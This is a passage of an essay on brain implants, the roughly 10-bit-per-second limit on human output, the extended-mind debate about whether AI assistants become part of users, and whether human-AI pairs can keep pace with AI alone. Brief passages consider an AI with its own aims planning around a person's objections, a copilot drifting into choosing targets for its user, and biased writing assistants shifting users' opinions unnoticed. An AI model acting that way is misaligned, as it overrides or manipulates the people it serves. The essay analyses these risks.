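University groups have published the most careful results. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute. Willett and colleagues, who built the speech system, reported in 2023 that it decoded about one word in four incorrectly with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In 2024 Card and colleagues described a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, whose implant decoded 97.5 per cent of his words correctly over more than eight months, with a vocabulary of the same size. He conversed at about 32 words a minute.

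Neuralink's figures come mostly from the company. Its N1 implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts the electrodes into the brain on flexible threads. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French digest of the company's announcements, reports 21 recipients at the end of January 2026, in trials across the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. By November the company claimed more than 30. One participant, a medical student, uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day, and another has fed himself with a robotic arm.

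Neuralink also says that several participants reached 8 to 10 bits per second with a cursor, and that one passed 10 within a week. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the right square out of 1,024 once a second therefore conveys 10 bits per second. The company says able-bodied people using a mouse also average 8 to 10, so the best implant users are about as fast as ordinary mouse users. This is a remarkable result for people who cannot use their hands.

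The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had a serious setback after his operation in January 2024, when several of the threads retracted from his brain and left fewer electrodes able to record. Neuralink says its later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious adverse events due to the device. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. The Drey Dossier, a commentator critical of the company, wrote on 1 December 2026 that the peer-reviewed paper Neuralink had promised on its human trials had not yet appeared.

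In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study used to support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the company didn't disclose the trial's size or length. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental.

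Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, is further from use. Musk said in January 2026 that the company was ready to launch it, initially at low resolution, pending regulatory approval, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. At the end of October no health authority had approved any Neuralink device, and the two open studies that Tesla Mag found on the company's trial page concerned device control and communication. Musk also promised a version of the cursor implant with three times the capability by the end of the year. Becker's Hospital Review quotes him promising on 31 December 2025 that the surgery would become almost fully automated in 2026.

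Several of Neuralink's rivals accept a weaker signal in return for less invasive surgery. Synchron passes a mesh with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Six people received it in a first American trial, and the company announced in 2024 that the device had caused no deaths or lasting disability within a year. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain, and in 2025 American regulators cleared it for use for up to 30 days. Paradromics, which like Neuralink puts electrodes into the brain tissue, got permission in late 2025 to test a long-term speech implant. In China, StairMed and researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported in 2025 that a man who had lost all four limbs was playing chess and racing games through their implant.

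The easiest way to compare these speeds with ordinary ones is to convert them all to bits. Zheng and Meister count five characters per word and about one bit per character of English. A character carries so little information because English is very predictable, as anyone can confirm by guessing the next letter of a half-finished word.

| Way of producing English | Words per minute | Bits per second | Source of the speed |
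|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, imagined handwriting | 18 | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink, fastest typing | 40 | 3.3 | Company figure, from Tesla Mag |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 | Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers |
| Implant, attempted speech | 62 | 5.2, before errors | Zheng and Meister |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 | Zheng and Meister |

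The typing figures look worse than Neuralink's cursor figure because they measure something different. In a cursor test, the computer picks the target at random, so every click is credited with the full information needed to identify it. The words in a letter are partly predictable, so each one carries less information than a random choice would. For now, a healthy person who wanted to talk to an AI quickly would do best to speak.

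### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Altman's company Merge Labs publicly announced a plan in January 2026 to build brain interfaces without electrodes in brain tissue. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) promises "much higher bandwidth" and says that AI will help interpret what users intend from limited and noisy signals. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the founders say they want to combine ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, with proteins inside neurons that would make the neurons' activity easier for ultrasound to detect. The electrodes in current implants reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby cells.

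Ultrasound can already detect brain activity indirectly, without any added protein. Active neurons draw in more blood, sound waves scatter off the red blood cells, and a computer maps where the flow has risen. This blood response takes seconds, much longer than a spike, which lasts a thousandth of a second. The picture is also coarse, with a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre according to Sumner Norman, one of the founders. A cube of cortex that size contains tens of neurons.

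Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, tested this method in monkeys. A decoder used blood flow to predict which of eight directions an animal planned to move in, then moved a cursor that way, with an average error below 40 degrees. Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces* adds that the system didn't need daily recalibration, which can take up to 15 minutes with other interfaces, so it would be more convenient for patients. But even a perfect choice among eight directions carries only 3 bits, and because neighbouring directions are just 45 degrees apart, errors of nearly 40 degrees lose much of that information. If each choice took three seconds, the channel would carry less than 1 bit per second.

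The skull is a further obstacle, since bone distorts and absorbs sound. Merge's first devices might sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from another company, Aleph, presents what the company called the most detailed image yet of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken with ultrasound through intact bone. This is a good sign for less invasive devices, but the image shows blood vessels, not the activity of nearby neurons.

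Writing with ultrasound is at an earlier stage. Several beams that meet at one point can change how often the neurons there fire. In sonogenetics, researchers also give chosen cells a gene for a protein that makes them respond to sound. The Salk Institute, where the method began, says its scientists first made it work in roundworms in 2015. They and others have since used it to manipulate mammalian cells, and a new grant will pay for work towards treating nerve damage in patients. In Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, Logan Thrasher Collins, a synthetic biologist with no connection to Merge, points out that the timing can be only as precise as the proteins' response. The gene may also end up in unintended cells.

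The journal Nature reported that Merge's technology will take decades to develop and that measuring blood flow is too slow to read a patient's intentions in real time, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*. The monkey experiment weakens the second objection slightly, because the decoder recovered a plan that the animal held in mind for a while, but it couldn't have followed a stream of words. Merge's reporter proteins are supposed to remove this delay, but they are the least developed part of the plan, and the company hasn't said how it would get them into neurons. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy, and notes that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

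Alex Blania, one of the founders, acknowledges that there is "still a lot of scientific risk" and expects the work to take many years. He also says they surveyed the field, which includes Neuralink, and concluded that nothing in it was on the path to where they wanted to go. Kurzweil, too, has moved towards a method without surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he has become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing an interface made from nanoparticles that the user would snort.

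### How much a person can send or take in

Zheng and Meister argue that a wider channel mostly wouldn't let people communicate faster, contrary to what all these companies assume, because people don't have much more to send. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

Their method is to count the different actions a person could have taken and to ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist produces two words a second, at five characters a word and one bit a character, which makes 10 bits per second. One might suspect that the fingers are holding the typist back, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from moving. In blindfold speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. The cube has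 about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so knowing its state takes 65 bits. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to look:

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{s}} \approx 11.8\ \text{bits per second}.$$

The contestant then took 7.3 seconds to solve it. If muscles were the main limit, looking at it should have taken much less time than solving it.

Memory champions take in information at similar rates. One who memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and one who memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10. They press keys very quickly, but they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist, so each press conveys less information.

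The senses gather information at a far higher rate. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the eye's 6 million or so cones could together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and conclude that the brain discards all but one bit in a hundred million. Other estimates put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, while *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a million. The review also cites estimates that conscious awareness takes in 100 bits per second or less. The size of the gap is uncertain, but it is very large on any of these figures.

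The figure of about 10 bits per second is also loose. Zheng and Meister's own survey gives rates from 5 to 50, with the highest for reading and recognizing objects, and lists speech at 39. The result also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), which compares human speech with animal calls, cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. The lower number is probably the better measure of how fast a speaker conveys a message, since listeners could guess much of the sound from the words.

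At 10 bits per second, a person produces 36,000 bits an hour, or 4.5 kilobytes, about the size of a page or two of plain text. Taking in information at that rate for a century, without sleep, would add up to less than 4 gigabytes. A language model that writes 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service, produces about 75 words a second. Counted in the same way as the typist's output, that is 375 bits per second, or some 170 kilobytes an hour. Even in a single conversation, the model therefore produces information nearly forty times faster than the person does, and it would still be about nine times faster if an implant quadrupled the person's speed.

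### Objections to the ten-bit limit

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the signals the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks and memories, though, he called the argument "pretty airtight". His objection matters for designing an artificial leg but has little bearing on Musk's goal of conveying thoughts to an AI, which doesn't require sending those signals.

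Angle replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, though as the head of Paradromics he has a commercial interest in the answer. He makes the good engineering point that an implant may have to record a great deal of neural activity to extract ten useful bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate that amounts to a few bytes. This justifies building devices with many electrodes, but it doesn't suggest that their users will think or communicate any faster. Angle accepts that Zheng and Meister's figures undermine the hope of transcending human limits through a faster interface.

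Angle's other argument is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when shown a picture of a cat and into the right hoop when shown a dog. Each throw conveys one bit. A paralysed player could take part by saying "left" or "right" to a robot, but would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Zheng and Meister had suggested that most paralysed people could steer their equipment by voice, but Angle thinks many would rather feel they were moving a limb than give orders to a machine. He is surely right that people value sight for more than learning which objects are in a room. This is a strong case for high-bandwidth implants as medicine, but it doesn't show that people could exchange more meaning with an AI, as Musk's argument requires.

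The strongest objection in Musk's favour is that the experiments could measure only behaviour. Every task required people to do something, such as press a key or recite digits, so a faster stream of private thought that never reached behaviour would not have shown up. Zheng and Meister regard the feeling of having such a stream as an illusion, which they name after Musk. Because a person could think any one of a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though they could think them all at once. Jiang is more cautious and treats the size of any hidden stream as an open question. He distinguishes the signals an interface can record from the brain states software can decode, and both from the messages a person can select and confirm as their own. Adding electrodes directly increases the signals recorded, but it increases the rate of confirmed messages only until the person's own pace of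 choosing becomes the limit.

Nobody knows why that pace is so slow. The brain seems to handle only one deliberate task at a time, and even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. A shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the cause. Zheng and Meister mention a realistic model of decision-making that used only 2,000 neurons, and calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough cells for 5,000 fruit fly brains. They suspect that humans inherited the limit from early animals, which needed to steer towards one source of food at a time. If so, an interface that reads the brain would not remove the limit. One that changed how the brain worked might conceivably do so, but no one has proposed a specific way to build it.

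A faster interface would still be useful. An average typist works at about 4 bits per second, so an implant that brought everyone up to 10 would more than double their speed, though dictation would do the same without surgery. A few bits can also achieve a lot when the listener knows the context. Zheng and Meister give the example of a paralysed person who says "sip beer" to a robot, which works out the dozens of movements needed. As AI gets better at guessing what people mean, they can do more with each bit, which weakens the case for brain surgery to send more.

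### The pace of implants and the pace of AI

Implants are improving slowly by the standards of AI. Stevenson and Kording's *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years for half a century. Implants in people have improved at a roughly similar rate. The 2004 implant had about 100 electrodes and Neuralink's in 2024 had 1,024, a doubling about every six years. If Neuralink delivers the threefold improvement Musk promised for 2026, and if that means three times as many electrodes, the doubling time since 2004 falls to about four and a half years.

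METR, which tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would take to do it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since reported doubling times of around four months. At the four-month rate, AI's task length would double eighteen times while electrode counts doubled once. The trend may not last, and METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. But even at the seven-month rate, task length would double ten times in that period.

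The two measures have different units, so the ratio between them is only a rough indication. A new recording method could also break the slow trend, which is the best reason to be interested in ultrasound. Without one, going from a thousand electrodes to a million would take ten doublings, or about sixty years. Electrode counts also probably overstate how much the implants have improved. Ten times as many electrodes and twenty years of better software brought the best users up to the speed of a computer mouse. If Zheng and Meister are right, the next tenfold increase will make cursors steadier and speech decoders more accurate but will not take users far beyond the speed of conversation.

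## When a machine is part of a person and when it is a tool

Musk told Wait But Why that he imagined an AI layer that "feels like it's part of you", and immediately added that "it's you". But something can feel like part of a person without being part of them. If an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in time with someone's own hidden hand, that person will often start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Conversely, someone under a local anaesthetic may feel nothing in their own leg.

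### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known account of when a machine counts as part of a person's mind. Its first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape by 90 degrees in imagination, but only about 300 to choose a button and rotate it on the screen. Players use the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. Suppose a future player has an implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason except its location to treat the button differently. Their general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking were it inside the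 head.

Clark and Chalmers then applied this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notes guide his actions just as her memory guides hers. If a twin with an identical brain had written 51st Street in his notebook, he would have a different belief and walk to the wrong place.

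Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the information a person can look up counts as that person's beliefs. Four features make the entries in Otto's notebook good candidates. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, and he automatically accepts what he reads. He also wrote each entry down because he had consciously accepted it. Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this last feature was necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

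Clark and Chalmers do not include speed in their list. They imagine a friend of Inga's, Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her brain. As long as she can recall the address without a struggle, she still believes it. If they are right, an AI could become part of a person despite the ten-bit limit that Zheng and Meister describe, and Musk's faster link would not be enough to make it part of one.

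Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into his notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their body. But they allow that experiences may depend only on the brain. So on their view, the notebook could hold some of Otto's beliefs even if all his feelings depended on his brain alone.

### Whether a connection is enough

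The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A plant depends on the sun, but the sun is not part of the plant. Adams and Aizawa also argue that marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own.

Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a neuron can think by itself, and that what matters is whether the larger system thinks. This answers the objection that paper is the wrong sort of material, but it leaves open where the larger system ends. We have to judge that by the four features, which make being part of the system a matter of degree. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking their notes has a weaker claim than Otto to believe what is written in them.

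Much of what people care about here doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always follows an AI navigation app. She is very good at getting around the city, but would have almost no navigation skills without the app. Whether it is part of her thinking or only a strong influence on it, she needs it to do her job. Telakivi and colleagues think that deciding whether the app is part of her as an agent also requires asking whether she is in control of what she does or someone is manipulating her. Otto hardly has to worry about manipulation, because his notebook isn't designed to influence where he goes.

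### Applying the conditions to an AI

A personal AI assistant meets some of Clark and Chalmers's conditions about as well as a notebook does.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A personal AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Otto rarely acts without it | Heavy users meet this while the service is running |
| Easy access | He turns to the right page | The user asks and gets an answer in seconds |
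| Automatic trust | He believes what he reads | Users meet this once they stop checking |
| Past acceptance | He wrote down what he had accepted | Saved notes can meet this, but new answers can't |

Past acceptance matters more for an AI than it did for Otto. Otto reads in his notebook what he wrote there himself, while an AI composes answers that its user has never seen. The user does not already believe an answer the assistant has yet to give. They may come to believe it after reading it, but people also come to believe what their friends tell them, and this does not make the friends part of their minds. The assistant's record of its user's appointments, decisions and reasons is a much better candidate for being part of the user's mind.

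Some cases fall in between. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for work that lies between what a person intends from within and what an outside process contributes. Suppose a writer begins a sentence without knowing how it will end, accepts the ending that an AI offers, and feels that this is what they meant all along. The ending may suit them, but they can't have recognized it as their own, because they had no ending in mind.

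Company updates weaken the comparison between an AI assistant and Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe what someone else had slipped into his notebook, and deliberately left the question open. When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, users may get different advice from the same saved notes. If the assistant were part of them, the company would have altered all their minds overnight. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes adding maintainability to the conditions for trusting an external resource. Hardly any user can maintain a commercial AI model the way Otto can maintain his notebook with a pencil.

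Serving millions of people does not by itself rule out a model being part of one person's mind. Clark and Chalmers accepted that a waiter at someone's favourite restaurant could store that person's beliefs about the best dishes, and waiters have other customers. But if the same model were part of ten million people, a single error in it could be an error in every one of them. It seems more sensible to treat each user's saved record as possibly part of that user's mind, and the model as a shared resource, like a library.

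A person could also become part of a machine's thinking. Clark holds that the human organism remains the core and the most active element of an extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this view and challenges it with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition". In lectures in Lisbon in 2024, the philosopher Susan Schneider defended the claim that many humans are becoming nodes in a global brain network. The parity principle is a test of whether two things form one thinking system, not of which one is in charge. If a superintelligence did nearly all the thinking and occasionally consulted a person about what people like, the person would have the role that the notebook has for its owner.

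An AI's aims are the hardest feature to reconcile with its being part of a person. Telakivi and colleagues use a definition by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, in which an "AI-extender" is not autonomous, though the person and the device together are. They write a person A with an extender E as A[E], a single agent, and two agents working together, such as a person and a colleague, as A + E. An AI that makes its own plans would be a second agent, A + E, however fast its connection to the person. This is a problem for Musk, because an AI strong enough to protect people from a separate superintelligence would probably need to plan by itself, which would make it less a part of anyone.

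One could reply that hunger also pushes people towards goals they didn't choose and is still theirs, so an AI that does this could be theirs too. The comparison is good only if the AI can't plan ways around the person's objections, or at least never does, because hunger can't.

### What Clark says about generative AI

Clark is fairly optimistic. In an interview that online-learning researcher Stephen Downes quotes on his website, Clark says outside information counts as part of the mind when it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core". He expects people to get used to this as they use more personalized AI. In his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, he argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. He cites human Go players, whose moves became more original after AI beat the best of them, as evidence that AI need not make people duller.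 He also wants people to get better at deciding when to trust these systems.

That advice is sensible, but it conflicts with the condition of automatic trust. Otto trusts what he reads in his notebook without checking it, which is partly why the notebook is so like a memory. Someone who checks every answer from an AI is treating it as an adviser, so a user who never checks has a better claim to have merged with it. But that user also has less protection if the AI is wrong. Users could reduce this conflict by learning when to doubt the AI, as people learn when to doubt their own memories, but this is unlikely to remove it while the AI has far more information than they do.

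Clark has also considered the reverse of Otto's case, a machine with a notebook. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks "Digital Andy" a question, the software looks for the passages closest in meaning and passes them to the model along with the question. The model's answers depend on the store, yet Smart and colleagues conclude that the model does not have an extended mind. So even Clark doesn't count every useful connection between a system and a store of information as an extended mind.

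### Feeling, causing and stopping an act

An act can be someone's own in several ways. They may feel that they did it, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Their intention may in fact have caused it, or they may have been able to stop it, even if the idea came from elsewhere. All three are usually true when a person picks up a cup, so it is easy to forget that some can be true without the others.

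In a 2009 study, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt a wish to move. With stronger current, some believed they had moved, although their muscles had not been active. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved a limb or their mouth but firmly denied having moved. The study was small and the patients had brain tumours, but it shows that electrical current can separate the feeling of moving from movement itself, which matters for any implant that stimulates the brain.

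People can cancel a movement they intend to make only until shortly before it starts. In a 2016 experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, people pressed a foot pedal whenever they liked while a computer monitored their brain activity for signs that a press was coming. When it detected one, it turned on a red light, the signal not to move. They could often cancel the movement if the light came early enough, but not if it came less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. If an AI acted on a person's intention within 20 milliseconds, as the fast loop that Buterin hoped for might allow, they would have no chance to change their mind, though the act might feel entirely theirs.

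This distinction also affects responsibility. Erler and Müller ask whether people would be fully responsible for a harmful command if a brain interface picked it up from an automatic thought that they could barely control. The person's brain would have caused the act, but the person might not have been able to veto it.

### An AI copilot for a brain interface

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, have built a system in which a person and an AI produce movements together, described in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee and colleagues, 2025). Three people without paralysis and one paralysed man wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. A decoder turned the signals into movement, while an AI "copilot" predicted the user's goal and helped to achieve it. In one task, participants moved a cursor to one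 of eight targets and held it there. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new places on a table, and a camera provided the copilot with images of the blocks.

With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast as he did without it. He also finished the block task in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do on his own. This is a large gain for someone who wants to pick things up, and the device is cheap and safe.

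The AI's share of the work is harder to state. In the time the man needed to hit 10 targets alone, he could hit 39 with the copilot's help, so about three-quarters of his hits depended on it. But the copilot wasn't given the target he was aiming for, and a guess among the eight would have been right about one time in eight. Most of the hits needed both of them, so it doesn't make sense to divide the credit.

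The man chose the target, and the copilot handled much of the movement towards it. People already move in much this way, since nobody consciously directs each muscle in their arm. The arrangement would be more worrying if the copilot began to choose the targets. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a system that predicts what a user wants will tend to favour what users have usually wanted. Lee and colleagues mainly report target hits and completion times. These results show that the man and the copilot caused the movements together, but not how far he felt that the movements were his, or how reliably he could have stopped a wrong one.

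### People who lived with implants

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019), the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six people with epilepsy about those feelings. The six had tested an implant in Australia that recorded their brain activity but didn't stimulate the brain. Software estimated how likely a seizure was and warned them with coloured lights on a handheld unit. The patients decided what to do about each warning, such as taking medicine or staying at home.

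One woman, who had had severe epilepsy since childhood, told Gilbert that she and the device had become one, and that with it she had found herself. She felt a deep loss when she later had to give it up, and Gilbert has since asked whether removing such a device against a person's will violates their rights. Her sense of union is striking because the implant only forecast seizures, and she could ignore the forecasts. But they let her plan her day and go out without fear, so the device gave her more control over her life, even though she couldn't control the software or how long she kept the implant.

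Another participant found the same kind of device distressing. Its warnings constantly reminded this person of being ill and made them feel they had lost control. Six people are too few to show how common either reaction is, and they were recalling past experiences. But these two participants had nearly the same device and were equally free to ignore it, so its design alone can't explain why one of them felt that it was part of her.

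Implants that stimulate the brain can also change how people feel about themselves. In 2017 Gilbert and colleagues published interviews with 17 people who had deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Some felt estranged from themselves after the operation, while others felt it had restored something the illness had taken. A person who feels more like themselves may be right, particularly when the treatment has removed a tremor or a fear. But they could also feel this way if the current had changed what they cared about, and the feeling would then be a poor guide to whether they had approved of the change.

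### Taking the AI's answer as one's own

In *Position: AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe similar problems in people who have no implant. They argue that AI already takes part in how people direct their attention, form beliefs and make decisions, so researchers should try to make the person and the AI safe as one system. They say such a system can fail in ways that include misattribution, in which people lose track of whether a thought or act was their own or the AI's, and "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over their judgement without reflection. They acknowledge that no one has directly tested their framework.

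One of the measures they suggest shows how difficult the testing would be. They propose to track how closely a person and an AI are joined by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one can learn about either's decisions from the other's. Mutual information is symmetrical:

$$I(H;A) = I(A;H).$$

Suppose that a person and an AI make a series of yes-or-no choices, with both answers equally likely. The mutual information is 1 bit per choice whether the AI always does what the person chose or the person always copies the AI. It shows that the two are closely joined, but not who is leading. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's answers depart from the AI's suggestions, which is a better way to tell who is leading.

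In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no AI, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the AI also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. They were free to reject its answers but often didn't. Small payments for correct answers, combined with feedback, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

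Being more confident in an answer differs from taking it for one's own, which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues came closer to measuring in 2023. They asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society, and gave some a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved the same way. Many hadn't noticed the bias. In a 2025 experiment by Tim Zindulka and colleagues, 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot, then tried a week later to remember which ones it had helped with. They made more mistakes about the source of work they had done with AI, especially if it had supplied only the idea or only the elaboration.

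Fiona Draxler and colleagues found in 2024 that people who had an AI write postcards for them often didn't feel that they owned the text, but still put their own names on it. They knew the AI had written it, so this wasn't misattribution. People probably feel more ownership when they contribute something or can't easily tell where the AI's part begins. An implant that delivered suggestions as thoughts would make that boundary much harder to find than a chat window does.

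Together, these results are good evidence that people can feel a thought or act is their own when they did not control it. The evidence is strongest for brief movements under electrical stimulation and for opinions and answers in short tasks on a screen. No one has yet studied a person who has lived for years with an implanted AI that has aims of its own, so nobody knows whether such a person would come to notice its influence or stop noticing it. A strong feeling of union can also accompany a real gain in control, as it did for the woman in Gilbert's study.

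A researcher could test control and the feeling of control separately with a system like the one in Los Angeles. On a few harmless trials, the researcher would make the copilot move toward the wrong block, record how often the user stopped it in time, and then ask whether the movement had felt like the user's own. If users didn't stop the mistakes but still said "I did that", their reports would not prove that they were in control.

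## Whether a person joined to an AI could keep up with AI alone

Musk hopes that people with implants will keep pace with AI, which assumes that a hybrid would be roughly as capable as the same AI alone. If it wouldn't be, merging could make people far more capable than they are today and still leave them behind. niplav gives a reason to expect this. While an AI is worse than people at most of a task, it limits what the pair can do, so every improvement to it improves the pair. Once it is better than people at most of the task, the person becomes the limit, because the person thinks more slowly and the AI has to translate its ideas into concepts a person can follow, which may get harder as those ideas become less like human ones. niplav still expects the pair to do better than the person alone, but it could fall behind competitors that use AI without a person.

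### A worked example

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much faster a job gets when only part of it speeds up. Let h be the share of the work that must pass through the person, measured by the time an unaided person would spend on it. Let s be the number of times faster than a person the AI does the rest. The pair then beats an unaided person by a factor of

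$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{s}}.$$

Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours, 5 per cent of it must pass through the person, and the AI works 10,000 times faster than a person. The human part takes 5 hours and the AI does the rest in 34 seconds, so the pair is about 20 times faster than an unaided person. An AI that could do the whole project itself would need 36 seconds. An implant that doubled the person's speed would make the pair about 40 times faster than an unaided person, but the AI alone would still be 250 times faster than the pair. A better AI would hardly help the pair, since even an infinitely fast one would save only 34 seconds.

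| Speed of the AI (person = 1) | Pair | Pair, with the person twice as fast | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 29 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 40 | 10,000 |

When the AI is only ten times faster than a person, the pair reaches about 70 per cent of the AI's speed and could easily make up the difference by doing better work. So the premise is quite reasonable for AI that is moderately faster than people, but it fails for AI that is much faster, unless the person's share of the work shrinks too. To reach half the speed of the fastest AI in the table, the pair would have to cut the human share to 0.01 per cent, or 36 seconds of the 100-hour project. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate, a person could convey about seventy words in that time, which is enough to choose between a few plans but not to check any of them.

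### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law covers only speed, and the comparison with AI alone assumes that the AI could do the human part just as well. Some work is worth less without a human in it. A family that asks an AI to design a house will want to choose the design themselves, even if the AI could save time by guessing their choice. A defendant may likewise prefer a human jury to a faster verdict from an AI. But people don't need an implant to take part in these ways, since the family can choose by looking at drawings.

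AI alone would also have to wait for the physical world. Suppose 5 per cent of the project is waiting for cells to grow, which nobody can speed up. AI alone is then only 20 times faster than a person. A pair in which the human takes a further 5 per cent is 10 times faster, so AI alone is only twice as fast as the pair, instead of 500 times as fast. Hybrids should therefore keep up for longest in fields such as construction and drug testing, and for the shortest time in software and mathematics.

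Running many projects at once wouldn't let the pair keep up with AI alone. The AI could work on one project while the person reviewed another, but each project would still need five hours of the person's attention.

### When people stopped helping chess computers

Chess players have been trying human-machine teams for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the first match of "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments admitted any combination of people and programs. Two amateurs who were expert with chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters. Their victory became a popular example of human and machine together beating either alone.

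The evidence was mixed even then. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later, stronger program to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error size.

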